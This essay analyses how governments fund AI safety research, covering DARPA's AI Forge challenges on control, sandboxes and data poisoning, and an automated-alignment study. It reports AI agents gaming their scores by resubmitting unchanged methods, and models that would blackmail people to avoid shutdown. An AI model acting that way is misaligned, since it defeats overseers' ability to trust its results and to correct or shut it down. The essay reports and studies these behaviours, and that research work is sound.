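In July 2026 the White House published *Science: A New Golden Age*, by Michael Kratsios, director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy. Its announcement, *OSTP Director Releases Landmark Report and Recommendations for Renewing American Scientific Discovery*, describes the report as the first comprehensive rethinking of American science since Vannevar Bush's.

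Kratsios argues that science has become slower and more cautious. He cites a study in which researchers spent nearly half of their federally funded research time on paperwork, and counts at least 270 new requirements on research grants between 1991 and January 2025. The average age of scientists leading NIH grants rose from 39 in 1980 to 51 in 2008. He thinks review panels tend to fund the proposals their members disagree about least, and that panels protect officials from blame because nobody is personally responsible for a panel's mistake.

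He also points to falling productivity. Companies get about one-eightieth as many new drugs for each billion dollars of research as they did in 1950, after inflation, and doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. But companies pay for most drug development and chip design, so federal review panels cannot be the main cause of these declines. To the suggestion that the easy discoveries have already been made, Kratsios answers that people have often thought so just before a breakthrough. That is true, but it doesn't explain why productivity has fallen.

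His complaint about the NSF's "broader impacts" criterion is weaker. He says it has distorted the choice of proposals and hurt the best researchers, but only one in twenty staff in the National Science Board's survey gave it more weight than intellectual merit. It may still have influenced what applicants wrote.

Kratsios wants agencies to use a wider range of funding methods:

| Method | How it works | Support he offers |
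|---|---|---|
| Golden tickets | One reviewer can rescue a proposal that the others dislike | A private foundation in Denmark has tried them |
| Fast grants | The agency decides quickly on a short application | A private programme decided in 48 hours on applications that took half an hour |
| Long grants | A scientist gets five years or more to pursue ambitious work | The study of Hughes investigators |
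| Prizes | The funder pays only for a result | A $10 million prize for private spaceflight drew hundreds of millions in research spending |
| Regranting | Working scientists receive money to pass on to others | Philanthropic intermediaries already do this |

He also recommends more agencies like DARPA, more X-Labs and more discretion for programme officers. His most useful proposal may be a unit in each science agency to run experiments on funding. NIH, for example, could choose at random which panels receive golden tickets and then compare the projects the panels fund. This experiment would avoid most of the problems in the Hughes and ARPA-E studies. However, a memo printed with the report asks agencies only to "assess whether" to create such a capability.

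Kratsios and the White House budget director, who both signed the memo, are more specific elsewhere in it. They ask for long grants with all the money set aside in the first year, and for fast grants decided in under a month. They also tell agencies to seek a larger share for basic and use-inspired research in their 2028 budgets. Agencies with research budgets of $3 billion or more had 90 days to explain how they would adopt the new practices.

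In *OSTP Vision for Science is a 'Golden Age' for Corporations* (2026), Cole Donovan of the Stand Up for Science Foundation, an advocacy group, dismisses the report as vague and unoriginal. He points out that agencies like DARPA date from 1958 and that X-Labs differ from existing national laboratories mainly in being new. He is right that few of the ideas are original, but old methods can still be worth using more. His criticism of vagueness fits the main report better than the memo.

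Donovan's objection to political control is more serious. The White House budget office has proposed rules that would give political appointees more say over research grants, which he thinks contradicts the report's promise to free scientists to pursue vital questions. He also notes that admissions to American PhD programmes fell between 2025 and 2026, by 13 per cent for domestic students and 17 per cent for foreign students, although 3 per cent more domestic students applied.

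Kratsios argues that elected governments should set priorities for public money, while scientists should be free to design and carry out the research. Truman gave a similar reason for vetoing the science foundation bill in 1947, and on this point Kratsios is closer to him than to Bush. But Truman wanted to appoint the foundation's director, and an appointee who can block a physicist's grant can influence which questions she studies, even if he never interferes with her experiments.

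### The NSF's budget in 2026

Congress gave the NSF $8.75 billion for the 2026 financial year, which ended on 30 September. With two weeks left, the agency had made 6,200 grants and committed $6.3 billion, according to *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* (Quinn, 2026). At the same point a year earlier, it had made 8,600 grants and committed $8.1 billion. In each of the four years before that, it had made more than 10,000 grants by mid-September.

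Some fields lost much more than others. Astronomy grants fell by half from their 2021–24 average, materials research grants by more than 40 per cent, and physics grants by only about 13 per cent (Zhang, 2026, *Astronomy, Materials Science Awards Plummet at NSF*). By late August, NSF's social sciences directorate had made 84 new awards, about 11 per cent of its usual number, according to *美国NSF发放新拨款数量40年来最少* (文, 2026), a Chinese summary of *Nature*'s reporting.

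According to the same article, much of the fall in new grants happened because the NSF kept about $1 billion in a central account. An NSF employee told *Nature* that most of that money was for a programme on "major research challenges" in areas such as advanced materials and AI. If so, the agency moved money from topics scientists had proposed to topics it had chosen itself.

The NSF has also started paying for most new grants in full upfront instead of in yearly instalments. Suppose an agency has $100 million a year and makes 125 new four-year grants annually, each worth $200,000 a year. In the year it switches to paying in full, it still owes $75 million on older grants, so the remaining $25 million pays for only 31 new ones. As the old grants end, the number rises again, reaching 125 by the fourth year. The NSF already paid many grants in full, so the change should have cut its new grants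 by a smaller share, and that part of the fall should be temporary. But the long, fully funded grants in the White House memo would have the same effect at any agency that now pays by instalment.

Congress had not settled the 2027 budget by mid-November 2026. McKenzie (2026) reports in *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* that House Republicans backed a 20 per cent cut for the NSF, about $1.75 billion from its 2026 level, while a Senate Republican draft proposed a modest increase. The split fits Widder's (2026) argument in *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* that the NSF has lost standing with the White House while the committees that set its budget have continued to defend it. The House proposal suggests, however, that this defence has limits.

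Government spending is frozen at the previous year's levels until 11 December. Congress has also blocked the budget office's new grant rules until at least that date, according to Education Week's *Senate GOP Proposes Steady Education Funding, Setting Up Budget Showdown* (2026). The Senate's education spending bill does not appear to extend the block.

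## How do governments fund AI safety research now?

In 2023 the NSF opened a grant programme for AI safety research, funded partly with private money, and took proposals in two rounds. In 2026 it joined DARPA in AI Forge, which pays universities to work on a published list of problems. Britain has two programmes that mix the grant and mission models in different ways.

### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

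NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a call for proposals, offered $20 million over two years. A "learning-enabled system" is anything that contains machine learning, such as a self-driving car or a chatbot. Each round had $10 million to fund up to five smaller projects, with at most $800,000 each over three years, and up to four larger ones, with at most $1.5 million each over four years.

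The NSF's partners were Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation with a long-standing interest in AI risk, and Good Ventures, the foundation that paid for most of its grants. Open Philanthropy recommended giving the NSF $5 million to pass on to researchers. The NSF barred both partners' employees from taking part in any proposal.

Scientists chose their own topics, but the NSF set limits on them. An applicant had to say in plain English what "safe" meant for the system, state the conditions under which it would stay safe, and explain how to test the claim. Someone working on self-driving cars might promise that the car would never come within a metre of a pedestrian unless heavy rain obscured its cameras' view. The NSF excluded research that would make a system safer only by making it more accurate at its usual task, as well as research on defending systems against attackers.

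According to the NSF, the first round gave $10.9 million to 11 projects. Researchers at the University of Virginia planned to search for rare but realistic situations in which driving software fails, then correct the software. A Princeton team wanted to build a supervisor that watches a robot and intervenes when it is about to do something dangerous. Other projects dealt with power systems and with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

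Only two of the 11 project descriptions were mainly about generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. A Harvard project sought mathematical assurances that such systems would behave as intended, and a team from UCLA and the University of Illinois planned algorithms to check the systems' output. Proposals were due in May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, and many applicants probably proposed extensions of work they already knew how to do. This is a predictable drawback of letting scientists choose what to study, though a good method for supervising a robot may be useful for a chatbot too.

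The NSF's programme closed to applications on 16 January 2024, after its two planned rounds, and the NSF has since archived it. Some of the four-year grants could still be paying researchers in 2028.

### Counting the NSF's other safety grants

The NSF also supports safety research through its ordinary computing grants, but it does not publish a total. The Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, tried to estimate one for the financial years 2018 to 2022 in *Trust Issues*. It searched the awards of the NSF's computing directorate for terms such as "machine learning" and found about 1,000 grants a year. It drew 100 at random from each year, read the titles and abstracts of all 500, set aside those not about AI, and sorted the rest by their main aim.

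About 10 to 15 per cent of the AI money each year went to what the Federation calls trustworthy AI:

| Main aim of the grant | Approximate share of AI funding |
|---|---|
| Robustness and safety: making systems reliable in unfamiliar conditions | 6% |
| Interpretability: explaining why a model gives a particular answer | 2% |
| Fairness: reducing bias | 2% |
| Privacy: letting models learn without exposing personal data | Under 1% in 2018, over 6% in 2022 |

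If grants with a secondary interest in one of these subjects count too, the share rises to about 18 per cent.

The Federation advises caution about its figures, and the samples are small. If 60 of the 100 grants in a year's sample were about AI, a 2 per cent share would be roughly one grant. If 12 per cent of the 60 concerned trustworthy AI, that would be about seven grants, and the true share could plausibly be between 4 and 20 per cent. Combining all five years would narrow the range to about 8 to 16 per cent. The overall estimate is therefore useful, but the apparent rise in privacy research could be due to three or four grants.

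The sorting also relied on how applicants described their aims, and some may have put the word "robust" in an abstract to please reviewers.

The Federation put the NSF's total spending on AI research at nearly $800 million a year, with only about $20 million of it going to programmes devoted to trustworthy AI. If its percentages held across the whole $800 million, robustness and interpretability, the categories closest to AI safety, would have received about $64 million a year, six times what Safe Learning-Enabled Systems offered annually. This estimate is rough because the Federation examined only one directorate, but it suggests that most of the NSF's support for safety research came through programmes without "safety" in their names.

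These figures end before ChatGPT. The NSF's current page on AI, NSF's *Super Intelligence*, gives its spending as over $700 million a year but does not separate out safety. (An executive order of 29 September 2026 told agencies to adopt the term "super intelligence".)

The Federation recommended that the NSF create more programmes for specific problems, make them a significant share of its AI budget, and pay particular attention to large models such as GPT-4. The Federation later proposed that the White House's forthcoming AI Action Plan prioritise research on AI assurance and security. The plan included a programme of this kind but put DARPA in charge.

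### How AI Forge got its topics

The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, called for a DARPA-led programme on interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness. DARPA was to work with the NSF and with CAISI, the government's AI testing and standards centre. The White House therefore chose the fields and the lead agency before any scientist proposed a project.

In January 2026 DARPA held a workshop to turn the three subjects into research problems. According to DARPA's *AI Forge*, the programme's first list of challenges, the participants included eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. *Frontier AI for National Security* (Marge, 2026) also lists the NSF and CAISI's parent institute. Neither mentions anyone from a university, although universities were to do all the research. By contrast, Mina Rees began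 setting up ONR's mathematics programme in 1946 by asking mathematicians what they wanted to work on.

DARPA consulted universities later, but by then they could only say which parts of the agenda they preferred. On 1 June 2026 it published the challenges and asked universities to describe their abilities and rank the three subjects in order of interest. It received nearly 130 responses.

DARPA justifies the programme with a version of the market failure argument. It says military users need AI that works under attack, in life-or-death situations and with old equipment, and that companies neglect these problems because solving them brings no immediate profit. This is convincing for some of the challenges, such as stopping an AI agent from carrying information between levels of secrecy. It is less convincing for others, such as keeping agents within their permissions, which any company that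 sells them has a commercial reason to do. Arrow's argument would still apply there to the part of the benefit that goes to rivals and the public.

DARPA also hopes that successful projects will lead companies to invest in the same problems. AI Forge would then need to fund only the risky early stage.

### The challenges and how they changed

The first list had 15 challenges, five for each subject. DARPA uses the three terms as follows:

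- **Interpretability** means making an AI system's behaviour understandable to people. One challenge concerns an agent that fails after a long series of steps. Researchers have to find which earlier step caused the failure without being able to look inside the model.
- **AI control** means making systems reliably do what their operators intend. One challenge asks for better sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what an agent can do. Checking every action would slow the agent down, so researchers might require approval only for the most dangerous actions and inspect a sample of the rest.
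- **Adversarial robustness** means keeping a system working while someone attacks it. An attacker might slip a few files into a model's training data so that the model misbehaves only when it sees a certain phrase. Nobody can inspect all the data, so one challenge asks for ways to limit the damage from files that nobody has found.

DARPA planned to revise the list every six months. The second list, in GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, has nine challenges and a fourth subject, AI assurance. (GovSignals is the company that runs the programme's website.)

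| Subject | First cycle | Second cycle | What the second cycle asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 5 | 2 | Predict failures as they emerge; establish what caused them |
| AI control | 5 | 3 | Keep agents within authorised bounds; check that people can still steer them when objectives change; control AI systems that do research on their own |
| Adversarial robustness | 5 | 2 | Keep a mission going against adaptive opponents; recover after an attack |
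| AI assurance | None | 2 | Verify scientific results that are beyond human expertise; justify continued trust in a system as conditions change |

The first list already included some assurance work, with the evaluation of AI for scientific discovery under interpretability and evidence for "mission assurance" under control. But AI systems that do research have become more prominent, going from one application of sandboxes in the first cycle to a control challenge of their own in the second.

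Several of the first list's narrower topics, such as poisoned training data and groups of cooperating agents, no longer have their own headings but could still fit under the broader ones. This breadth gives scientists more freedom than a list of military problems might suggest, because someone who already studies why models fail can enter the second cycle without changing her question much. But she must still connect it to one of the nine challenges, and the list may change again before she has results.

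### How AI Forge chooses and pays for projects

DARPA leads the Governing Council, which selects the projects, and the NSF co-leads it. Marge, the programme manager, also shows two advisory boards in his slides, one of AI companies and one of national security agencies. The nonprofit Riverside Research handles the paperwork and signs the contracts with universities.

The process, as GovSignals' *About AI Forge* sets it out, has six main steps:

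1. Riverside Research sends the call for proposals to universities that have joined the forum.
2. A university submits a summary of up to five pages on one challenge.
3. The Governing Council picks some of the teams to present their ideas at a Pitch Day.
4. The council chooses the winners.
5. Riverside Research negotiates a subcontract with each winner's university.
6. The team works for 12 months and demonstrates its results to the council.

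The NSF provides its name and staff to AI Forge, but the program apparently doesn't use the NSF's usual and best-known procedure, review by a panel of outside scientists. The published rules mention a technical review but no such panel.

Each university may enter only one summary per cycle, so a university with many AI groups may do much of the selection itself before DARPA sees any summaries. Researchers can join another university's team, which softens the rule somewhat.

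Only American universities and military academies can lead a project. Independent nonprofits, which could apply for grants under the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program, can take part only as a university's partner, with approval. National laboratories cannot take part.

Project leaders must be American citizens or permanent residents. Other foreign researchers can work on a project, but every foreign participant, including a permanent resident, needs approval before Pitch Day. This could be a serious obstacle in computer science, where many doctoral students come from abroad. The agencies have not explained the rule in detail. Security is the obvious reason, but that reason is harder to defend when anyone will be able to download the results.

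The results are supposed to be open. DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), the request it sent to universities in June, says participants should share their inventions with one another, preferably under a liberal open-source licence, and tells universities that cannot accept this not to respond. The later rules encourage the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software. They also require the work to qualify as fundamental research, the government's category for unclassified research that scientists normally publish. But in the June request DARPA also asked universities whether they could handle classified work, so it may want secret follow-up projects.

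AI companies have good reasons to take part. According to Marge's slides, they contribute computing power and credits for using their models, and receive early software, inventions, access to talented researchers and help with secure facilities. The companies also helped choose the problems and will advise on research that may expose faults in their own products. Their conflict of interest is milder than the one Truman objected to in 1947, because they only advise the council and do not receive the awards. But a company would still prefer that outsiders study some faults and not others.

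Access to the companies' models could be the most valuable thing AI Forge provides, because universities cannot afford to build such models themselves. In the first cycle, researchers use the models through the cloud at no cost to their project budgets. This should be enough for many challenges, such as finding ways to make an agent leave its sandbox, which mainly requires running the agent many times. But researchers studying the calculations inside a model need to see them, and ordinary cloud access to a company's model does not reveal them. The published rules do not guarantee such access. These researchers may have to use open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download, and hope their findings also hold for the companies' best models.

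### The size of the awards

The June request described projects costing $750,000 to $3 million or more. The first cycle capped projects at $1.5 million, including the university's overhead. If a university charges 55 per cent overhead on direct research costs, that leaves about $970,000 for salaries, students and travel.

The largest Safe Learning-Enabled Systems grants had the same limit but were spread over up to four years, so AI Forge can pay a team up to four times as much per year. The team can hire experienced researchers quickly, but it cannot promise a new doctoral student support until graduation. To continue after 12 months, it would have to win another award or find another funder.

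DARPA expects to make "several" awards a year, but the call gives no total budget. Eight awards at the first cycle's limit would cost $12 million a year, plus the cost of computing. That would make AI Forge about as large as Safe Learning-Enabled Systems was.

It is not clear whether any money has reached a university yet. The first cycle had closed by 27 August 2026, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge*. At about the same time, the programme's website listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects. On 24 October DARPA's page still did not mention any awards. DARPA may have chosen winners without announcing them, since contract negotiations come after selection. But it published its second list of challenges before reporting any results from the first.

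### The American programmes compared

| Choice | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | AI Forge |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To advance the science of safe AI systems | To make AI reliable and secure enough for national security uses |
| Who picks the topics | Scientists, within the NSF's definition of safety | The White House picked three fields, and companies and agencies helped define the problems; scientists propose how to solve them |
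| Who judges proposals | Outside scientists review them and NSF staff decide | The Governing Council, led by DARPA and the NSF |
| To whom the programme answers | The NSF, which answers to the President and Congress | DARPA and the NSF, with defence and intelligence agencies advising |
| Who may see and own the results | Researchers publish; universities usually hold any patents | Anyone may use the software under a permissive licence |

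AI Forge fits the mission model in both its purpose and its choice of topics. It is more directed than the early ONR was, and it is unusual for DARPA because a council makes the decisions that a programme manager normally would. Its ownership rules are more open than those of many grant programmes.

Some people in AI safety have welcomed AI Forge. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shared Marge's letter to researchers and called the programme a crucial step towards getting alignment research into government and military systems. (Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend.) The post judges AI Forge by whether the government will use the research, a question Safe Learning-Enabled Systems mostly left to others.

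### Two British programmes

The UK AI Security Institute tests frontier models and advises the British government on their risks. This operational task would normally put its funding in the mission model, but its Alignment Project, launched in July 2025 with £15 million, works much more like a grant programme. The institute published a broad research agenda, ranging from interpretability to economics and the theory of computation, and invited researchers in any country to propose projects. Grants run from £50,000 to £1 million, and some recipients also get computing power.

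The fund's money comes from the British and Canadian governments, charities, and companies including Anthropic and Amazon. In February 2026 the British government announced that OpenAI and Microsoft had joined and that the fund had grown to £27 million. It also announced the first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries, and a second round for that summer.

The Alignment Project is closer to the early ONR than AI Forge is. Its patron has a security purpose but accepts that a mathematician abroad might know better than its own staff what is worth trying. The project depends more directly on AI companies than AI Forge does, because they contribute to the fund that supports outside research on their technology. If they stopped, the institute would have to find the money elsewhere or make fewer grants.

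Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) uses the mission model's method without an operational task. Parliament created it in 2022, partly modelled on DARPA, but did not make it responsible for equipping the armed forces. Its programme directors choose an ambitious goal and fund several teams to reach it, and ministers do not pick the projects.

In 2024 the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme devised by the mathematician David Dalrymple. The goal is to use mathematical proofs to check what a powerful AI system proposes to do. For an electricity grid, for example, engineers would write a model of how the grid behaves and a list of outcomes to avoid, such as a blackout. The AI would propose how to run the grid and supply a proof that, according to the model, the risk of a blackout stayed below an agreed limit. A simpler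 program would check the proof. If the proof failed, an older and more trusted controller would take over.

This might give much stronger assurance than testing, because a test covers only the situations someone thought to try. But the proof is only as good as the model of the grid, and such a model is much harder to write for a chatbot that talks to millions of people. ARIA exists partly to take large risks on contested ideas such as this, and the Alignment Project's 60 smaller projects are a sensible complement.

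### How the sums compare

Funding for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, the Alignment Project and Safeguarded AI adds up to about $136 million at $1.35 to the pound. This figure covers several years and includes some private money. It leaves out AI Forge, which has no published total, and the safety research that governments fund through ordinary grants.

| Programme | Sum | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
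| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $20 million | Two rounds of grants, 2023 and 2024 |
| AI Forge | Up to $1.5 million per project | First cycle, for 12 months each |
| Alignment Project | £27 million | The fund as of February 2026 |
| Safeguarded AI | £59 million | The whole programme, as announced |
| Open Philanthropy's 2025 call | About $40 million | Planned grants for technical AI safety research |
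| Genesis Mission, Phase II | $159 million | Twelve projects chosen in October 2026 |

Philanthropists remain important funders of AI safety research. When Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, invited proposals in February 2025, it expected to spend about $40 million in five months. That is twice what the NSF had planned to spend on its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program over two years, and some of the money for that program had come from Open Philanthropy.

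The American government spends far more on using AI for science than on AI safety research. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to double the country's scientific productivity with AI. MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects* reports that the first call for proposals made $293 million available. The largest of those 278 projects will receive $60 million over three years to help build and run nuclear facilities, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). The same amount would fund 40 AI Forge projects at the first cycle's funding limit.

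On 8 October 2026 the Department of Energy announced 12 larger awards worth $159 million, more than Safe Learning-Enabled Systems and the two British programmes combined. *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) describes one that will fund the development of AI to design and run particle accelerators autonomously across several national laboratories.

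Two of AI Forge's nine new challenges are controlling AI systems that do research and verifying results that people cannot check for themselves. The Department of Energy is already paying scientists to build this kind of system. It has chosen nearly 300 Genesis projects in a year, and AI Forge has not yet announced its first project. Spending on AI safety need not match spending on the use of AI, however, since a laboratory can cost much less to make safe than to equip.

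## Is AI safety research ready for missions, or does it still need open grants?

A mission needs a goal, such as keeping an aircraft's estimate of its position accurate to 100 metres for ten hours. AI safety has no single goal of this kind, and one argument for open grants starts from that fact:

1. A mission needs a goal specific enough for a test to show whether researchers have reached it.
2. AI safety researchers do not agree on their goals or on how to test for them.
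3. Researchers who choose their own topics are more likely to find good goals than an agency that fixes them now.

This argument is about the field's maturity. Others are about speed, access to models, the supply of researchers, the variety of ideas and the incentives of companies, and they do not all favour the same kind of funding.

### Do researchers agree on the goal?

Most of the disagreement is about alignment research, which some researchers call "pre-paradigmatic". According to the guide *Pre-paradigmatic*, they mean that the field has no generally agreed concepts, theories or methods, although they recognise a common cluster of problems.

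Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish three goals that researchers pursue under the same name:

- An AI system should reliably do what its users and developers want.
- It should not make social problems worse, for example by spreading misinformation.
- A very capable future system should not pursue aims of its own that lead it to take control from people.

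These goals can conflict. Suppose an agency pays for research that makes chatbots state fewer falsehoods. That work serves the first goal and probably the second. But people worried about the third may object, because a system that understands its situation better could also deceive its overseers more effectively.

The confusion also affects ordinary research papers. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026), a review of English-language research on language processing, finds that papers often don't specify what they are aligning a system with, whose values they mean, or how widely their results apply. This makes it hard to compare claims across papers.

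This is good evidence that "solve alignment" would be a bad mission, but an agency can choose a narrower one. Physicists disagree about a great deal, but DARPA can still ask them for a better sensor. The second premise has to hold for particular problems, and for some it is false.

In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, lists several measurable problems. One is how to train a strong model when only a weaker model is available to teach it. Suppose the weak model answers 60 per cent of questions correctly, and the strong model would reach 80 per cent if it learned from perfect answers. If it reaches 75 per cent after learning from the weak model's flawed answers, the training method has recovered 15 of the 20 missing points, or three-quarters of the gap. A programme manager could easily set a milestone for the share of the gap recovered.

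The third premise is also uncertain. Researchers often propose what they already know how to do, and many winners of the NSF's 2023 safety grants probably did the same.

### The automated researchers

The best evidence that some safety problems are ready for missions comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026). Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AI agents ten known failures to reduce, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), and obeying malicious instructions hidden in a document.

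For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, and described it in writing before seeing any results. It then trained a small open-weight model for about half an hour on one advanced chip. A separate program scored the model, and the agents shared their results. They could not use test questions as training data or copy answers from a stronger model.

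The score measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect one the new training closed. If a model told the truth on 40 per cent of questions before training and 70 per cent afterwards, it had closed half the gap. Each failure had three to five tests, and Chen and colleagues combined their scores with a geometric mean, which lowers the score for uneven results and gives zero to a method that makes no progress on one test. A method that closed 90, 90 and 10 per cent of the gap on three tests would have an ordinary average of 63 but a geometric mean of 43.

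Anthropic reports that the agents closed 26 to 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the best method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and for almost every failure they helped in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. But the gains did not generalise when agents had only one test to improve on, so a mission would need several good tests for each failure.

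Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas on seven of the failures. The researchers averaged 2.5 years' experience, and each had up to eight hours. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, not counting the chips. At that rate, five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, while one researcher paid $150 an hour for eight hours would cost $1,200.

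Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts. Anthropic's chart for deception shows the agents closing 85 per cent of the gap and humans 20 per cent, but the human figure is an average of six researchers' proposals. The agents' best method was only 20 per cent better than the best human one.

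In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. After 60 hours it had closed 65 per cent of the safety gap, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. This result is weaker evidence than the main experiment's, because Sonnet 5 was improving its score on the same kind of simulated conversation used to measure the final result.

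A monitoring system found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts (2.4 per cent). In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. The monitor and the agents were both Claude Opus 4.8, so the figure includes only cheating that the model detected in its own attempts.

### What the tests leave out

The study covered only failures that already had tests. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements would last through further training on other tasks, or whether the methods damaged abilities the study did not measure. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, argues that current methods often change a model's behaviour only superficially, so the model fails again in unfamiliar situations.

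The strongest argument against optimism about measurement is in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute. It begins with the question of how likely it is that the next model pursues a hidden goal, which is what a government would most want to know. Nobody can safely find out by putting the model in charge of something dangerous and watching. Researchers have to use indirect tests and judge what the results mean, and people may be systematically bad at this kind of judgement.

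Combining the tests is difficult too. Suppose five tests would each miss a dangerous model 20 per cent of the time. All five will miss it about once in 3,000 cases if their mistakes are independent, but once in five if they share a single blind spot. A mission could therefore meet all its milestones and still leave officials far too confident that a model is safe.

Other sciences have recovered from major mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until later experiments and theory corrected them. Bowkis and colleagues fear that alignment researchers could correct their mistakes only after a company has released a dangerous system.

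Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, however, reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough. He expects progress to be smooth enough for people to fail many times and learn from it. Leike is also fairly optimistic, but says researchers are still working "on easy mode" because they can read and understand what today's models produce. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether people will be able to recover from the first serious failure, and no benchmark can settle that in advance.

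*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a more general reason for caution. Performance tests may be enough to guide work on AI capabilities, but alignment also concerns what systems must not do, which requires clear concepts as well as good test scores.

The argument from maturity therefore holds for failures that nobody can yet define or measure, but not for known failures that have several good tests. This makes it awkward for a government to fund missions at universities, because the easiest problems to write into a mission are also the ones that agents can already work on for $4 an hour. University researchers might be more useful finding new failures and building tests for them. An agency could make that a mission too, as DARPA did when it included more credible tests of robustness in its first list of challenges.

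### Speed

Supporters of missions can argue that grants are too slow for AI safety research. AI models change quickly and findings about old models may not apply to new ones, so a short project is worth more than a long one.

The first of these premises is easy to check. According to Leike, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September and Opus 4.5 on 24 November. The gaps are 130 and 56 days, an average of 93. The table shows how many new models a company would release at that pace during different kinds of research.

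| Period | Days | New models |
|---|---|---|
| One university's average wait for a successful NSF proposal | 395 | 4 |
| The same wait, then a three-year grant | 1,490 | 16 |
| AI Forge, from its June 2026 list to 24 October, then a one-year project | 510 | 5 |
| A five-year doctorate | 1,825 | 19 |

The AI Forge figure is a minimum, because DARPA had not announced any awards by 24 October.

The second premise is sometimes true. Leike writes that several models from early 2025 would blackmail people to avoid being shut down. After Anthropic made some simple changes to its training, this kind of behaviour fell to almost nothing in its tests from Sonnet 4.5 onwards. A professor who applied in May 2025 for a grant to study it in Opus 4 could have found it almost gone from Anthropic's newest model 130 days later, long before the NSF decided on her application.

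She would have been safer with a more general question, such as why training on one task changes a model's behaviour on another. Mathematical results would last longer still. The second premise is a good reason not to spend three years on the faults of one product, but weak grounds for avoiding all long grants. New releases also differ in importance, and two gaps between one company's models are a small sample.

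Most of the avoidable delay comes before the research starts. If an agency cut its decision time from 395 days to 30, it would save a year, the length of an AI Forge project. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) warns that traditional bureaucratic processes could leave federal AI efforts "perpetually behind the curve". That criticism applies to any slow agency, including a mission agency that spends months drawing up a list of problems, but not to a grant agency that decides quickly.

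### Access to models

Dangerous behaviour may appear first in the most capable models, and companies control those models and most of the computers that can run them. If so, a grant that gives a professor only money may leave her studying the wrong systems. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that research needing frontier models and large amounts of computing is often difficult for outsiders, but that companies have no particular advantage in many other kinds of useful work.

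| Research | What it requires | Can a university do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Theory, for example on how a weak checker can verify a stronger system's work | People and time | Yes |
| Training small open-weight models to avoid a known failure | An advanced chip for half an hour per attempt | Yes |
| Testing a company's released model from outside | Paid access | Yes, within the company's terms |
| Studying the calculations inside a large open-weight model | Several advanced chips | With a bigger budget |
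| Comparing a frontier model before and after its safety training | Unreleased versions of the model | Only with the company's help |

The automated-researcher study included two of these kinds of research. A university could repeat most of the main experiment, since the target models were small and Anthropic has released the code. Only Anthropic could repeat the experiment with the early version of Opus 4.8, because no one else has that version.

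Computing power may become a bigger obstacle as researchers study harder failures. Chen and colleagues note that some failures may appear only when an agent works for days. One chip can test 48 methods in a day if each trial takes half an hour, but it would need 96 days if each trial took two days. A professor would then have to choose her experiments much more carefully or find many more chips.

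In AI Forge, access to models comes with a mission. A grant agency could negotiate the same terms but let researchers propose what to do with the models. A company might be less willing to agree if it did not know what the researchers would study.

### People

Bush thought the supply of scientists limited how much research the country could do, and he wanted the government to pay for students as well as projects. A modest AI safety version of his plan might pay for 30 new doctoral students a year. If each took five years, the programme would support 150 at a time. Assuming tuition, living costs and computing came to $100,000 a year per student, it would cost $15 million a year, as much as ten AI Forge projects at the first cycle's funding limit. About 180 students could have finished after ten years if nobody dropped out.

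The argument for this programme is that safety research lacks trained people, that training them takes years, and that one-year projects cannot pay for that training. The third claim is almost true by definition, and the second is true of most sciences.

The first is harder to judge. More than 3,700 people applied for one set of fellowships, according to FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. That suggests plenty of interest, but these fellowships were for public policy, and applicants who want to write legislation may not want to train models.

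AI might also reduce the need for researchers before the first students graduate. Leike writes that by early 2026 Claude was writing almost all of his team's research code. In an informal poll in late 2025, managers of alignment teams said they would give up 10 to 25 per cent of their staff to keep their AI tools. If 75 people with the tools do as much as 100 without them, each is about a third more productive. That gain is large but well short of replacing researchers, though the tools have improved since the poll.

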